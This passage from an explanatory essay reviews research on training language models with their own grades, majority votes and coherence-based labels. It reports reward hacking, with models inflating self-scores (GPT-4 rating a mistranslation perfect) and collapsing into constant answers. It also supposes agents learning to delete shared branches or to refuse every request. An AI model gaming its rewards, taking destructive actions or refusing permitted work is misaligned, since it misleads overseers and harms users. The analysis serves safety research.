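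The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. Large models did almost as well when asked to revise without writing a criticism first. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the instruction to be less harmful, rather than from the model working out what was wrong.

Too much training produced assistants that were overly harsh or that added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues noticed this by reading the responses, and used their own judgment to rewrite some principles to discourage overreaction. They also judged that the feedback model was too confident when it reasoned step by step, because it became almost certain of every choice, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

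### Training the judge along with the model

The reward model in Constitutional AI stays fixed while the assistant learns. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let the judge change too. Their model, based on Llama 2 70B, wrote four responses to each prompt and graded each one out of five. They trained it to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest, then repeated the process with the updated model as both writer and judge.

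The judge's agreement with human rankings of response pairs rose from 78.7% before any self-training to 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. But a larger gain, from 65.1% to 78.7%, had already come from training on 1,630 sample gradings selected because they matched human rankings.

The model's answers also grew to 2.3 times their original length. Judges tend to favour long answers, so some of the model's apparent progress may have been padding, although the researchers preferred the later versions in blind comparisons. They did not test safety, which they list as future work.

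A judge that stops improving makes reward hacking more likely, where a model earns high scores without doing what the scores are meant to measure. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a proposed remedy called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own gradings and trains on the results. This may make the model a better judge, but if it can't recognise an error in a response, it may also miss that error when it checks a grading.

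Developers have less need for self-grades where software can check an answer, as in much of maths and programming. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) calls such checks the most reliable basis for reinforcement learning. Self-grades are more tempting where no such check exists, which includes most safety decisions. Many recent methods reward the model for agreeing with itself or for being confident, without asking for a written grade.

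### Higher scores for work that is no better

Some experiments separate the effect of repeated self-grading from the effect of training. In *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), models translated sentences, criticised their translations and rewrote them for ten rounds. The software kept a new version only if the model scored it higher than the last. Scores ran from −25 to 0 for a perfect translation, and the researchers calculated

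bias = average of (model's score − true score)

For translations from Yoruba into English, they took the true scores from a graduate student's ratings.

| Model | Bias at the start | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student found no measurable improvement in the translations. GPT-4 had translated a sentence about four-month-old mice as one about four rats. The mistake was still there after two revisions, and the student still scored the translation −11, but GPT-4's own score had risen from −11 to a perfect 0.

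Xu and colleagues call this self-bias, but some of it could arise without favouritism. Keeping the highest-scoring version also selects for scores that are too high by chance. If a grader with purely random errors scored eleven equally good translations, the highest score would be about 1.6 standard deviations too high on average. The figures also include any general leniency, because the researchers did not compare these scores with the same models' scores for other systems' translations.

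In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge of college application essays. Over five rounds, the judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the readers'.

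The gap was large when author and judge saw the same number of previous rounds, but not statistically significant when the numbers differed. GPT-4 inflated its scores less. These results are consistent with the evidence that a fresh context reduces leniency, though they concern writing style, where readers' tastes differ.

Neither experiment changed the models. If a developer had trained GPT-4 on the translations it scored highest, it would have learned to write about four rats and to rate the result as perfect.

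### Rewarding the most common answer

Majority voting can make a model's answers more accurate without any training. Using the vote as a training reward is riskier, because it also changes the model's answers in future votes.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On 80% of question types it is right in 70% of samples, and on the other 20% it is right in only 30%. Its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, or 62%

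If the developer rewards every answer that matches the majority, training makes the majority answer more common. That answer is right on the easier questions but wrong on the harder ones, so the model gets the harder questions wrong more often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, even if that answer is wrong.

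| Question types | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Two runs agree, before | Two runs agree, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (80%) | 70% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Harder (20%) | 30% | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| All | 62% | 80% | 58% | 100% |

Overall accuracy rises by 18 points, but the model now always fails a harder question that it used to get right three times in ten.

Training also makes the errors harder to find, because the model's runs no longer disagree on any question. Before training, ten runs on a harder question would include at least one right answer 97% of the time, and the disagreement would give a developer a reason to look. It wouldn't show which majority answers were wrong, since the easier questions would produce just as much disagreement.

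The same could happen with actions. Suppose an agent told to "clean up old branches" deletes shared branches in seven of ten trial runs. If the developer rewards the most common choice, the agent will learn to delete them every time.

Other self-generated rewards work similarly. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. A mistake the model often makes therefore gets a higher reward than a correct answer it rarely gives.

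### When wrong labels cancel out

The example assumes that training changes the answers to each question separately. In a real model, training on any question changes the same shared weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang found that at practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions in the batch accounted for the rest.

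The effect of wrong labels depends on whether their errors have something in common. If 100 wrong labels each push the weights a distance e in unrelated directions, together they move the weights only about √100 × e, or 10e. If they all push in the same direction, the total is 100e. The effects of correct labels also add up, because correct labels tend to push in a shared direction.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by changing some correct labels to wrong ones, at random or by a rule based on response length. They then compared the direction of the resulting update with the direction that correct labels would give. On their measure, 1 means the directions are the same, and a negative value means the update points away from the correct direction.

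| Share of labels made wrong | At random | By response length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. The mistakes that majority voting made on maths problems behaved like the random ones. Training on majority answers also corrected some mistakes. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 hard test problems. After brief training on other problems, it was right on 13 of them, whereas the simple example would predict none.

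But training on correct answers still worked better. Over a full set of 500 problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, almost as much as training on correct answers (26.2). The accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on correct answers. Most of the gain from majority-vote training therefore came from bringing single answers closer to the vote, as in the example.

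### Improvement followed by collapse

With longer training, a model rewarded for agreeing with itself may learn an easier way to do so than answering correctly. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* rewarded a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for answers that matched the majority of its 32 attempts at each problem. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy matched what it reached when trained on correct answers. On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

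The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had started to write near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earns the highest possible reward because the answers always match.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a collapse in which the model's reasoning stayed mostly orderly, but the model inserted a consistent wrong answer at the end. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that all but one of the models trained for a long time on majority-vote rewards developed problems. The exception was a model specialised in maths, which still collapsed when the reward was its own confidence.

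In the 2025 experiments, taking the majority answers from the original model, instead of updating them during training, prevented the collapse. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed it. The researchers could also tell when to stop training by checking accuracy on 1% of the training set, or about 174 problems, but they needed the correct answers to those problems.

### From maths to safety

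The same collapse could happen when a model is trained on its own safety grades, because a model that refuses every request, or allows every request, agrees with itself perfectly. The timing of the collapse is less likely to carry over from maths, since it varied even between sets of maths problems. A developer might take longer to notice constant refusal than a meaningless maths answer, because refusal can look like caution.

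The finding that errors cancel out probably applies less well to safety decisions. A mistaken norm, such as never saying how much paracetamol is toxic, affects every case it covers, while a slip in algebra may affect only one problem. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail where errors are shared like this.

Stopping early is also harder without ground truth. People can look up the answers to 174 maths problems, but for safety decisions someone has to establish what was safe.

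### Labels chosen to fit together

The best evidence for training without outside labels comes from a method that asks for more than repeated agreement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a whole set of examples so that the labels make sense together. It scores a set of labels as

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

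Mutual predictability is how well the model can predict each label from the others, measured as a sum of log-probabilities. α sets its weight in the score. Suppose the examples are "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests" and the reverse of each. Marking both original claims true and both reversals false scores well, because the labels fit a single idea of harmlessness and don't contradict one another. ICM starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and usually keeps the changes that raise the score.

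Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on these labels and compared them with models trained on correct or human labels.

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) |

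On the last task, which partly concerns safety, ICM predicted the majority view of four people better than the human labels did. The researchers also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, that assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. But another Anthropic reward model produced the scores, so the safety advantage is also a model's judgment.

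The circularity argument still applies to these results, because the test labels came from outside the model. But the results show that a model can contain a good deal of knowledge that simple questions don't bring out. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls such methods semi-supervised in the context of the whole training process.

ICM works only if the right concept is already salient to the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the poems revealed this preference. ICM also needs a rule against contradictions, because without one it almost always gave every pair of replies the same label. People still have to choose the question, and Wen and colleagues say people must also check whether the model interprets a principle as intended.

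### Later tests of coherence

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, found that these tasks were easier than they looked. Putting a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correct ones. On the misconceptions task, ICM's rule against contradictions used the correct labels to decide which answers belonged together, so some information about the correct answers leaked into the method.

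In a repeat run of ICM on the helpful-and-harmless task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, below chance. Someone without correct labels could not have known when to stop. On larger training sets, correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, while simpler label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. ICM was not tested on sets of that size.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used harder tests on several methods, including a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. They were also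 about as confident in their verdicts on political values as in their verdicts on maths, which is a bad sign for disputed safety norms.

One test involved a real safety judgment, telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, every method trained on them had an AUROC of 0.75 or less. Most of a working agent's decisions are also safe, so a developer would face much the same problem and, without labels, wouldn't notice the failure.

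The one method that did better used labels from a different task. Canavan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity while the model judged which of two numbers was larger, a task whose right answers are easy to supply. The classifier separated malicious commands from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 for the smaller 8B model.
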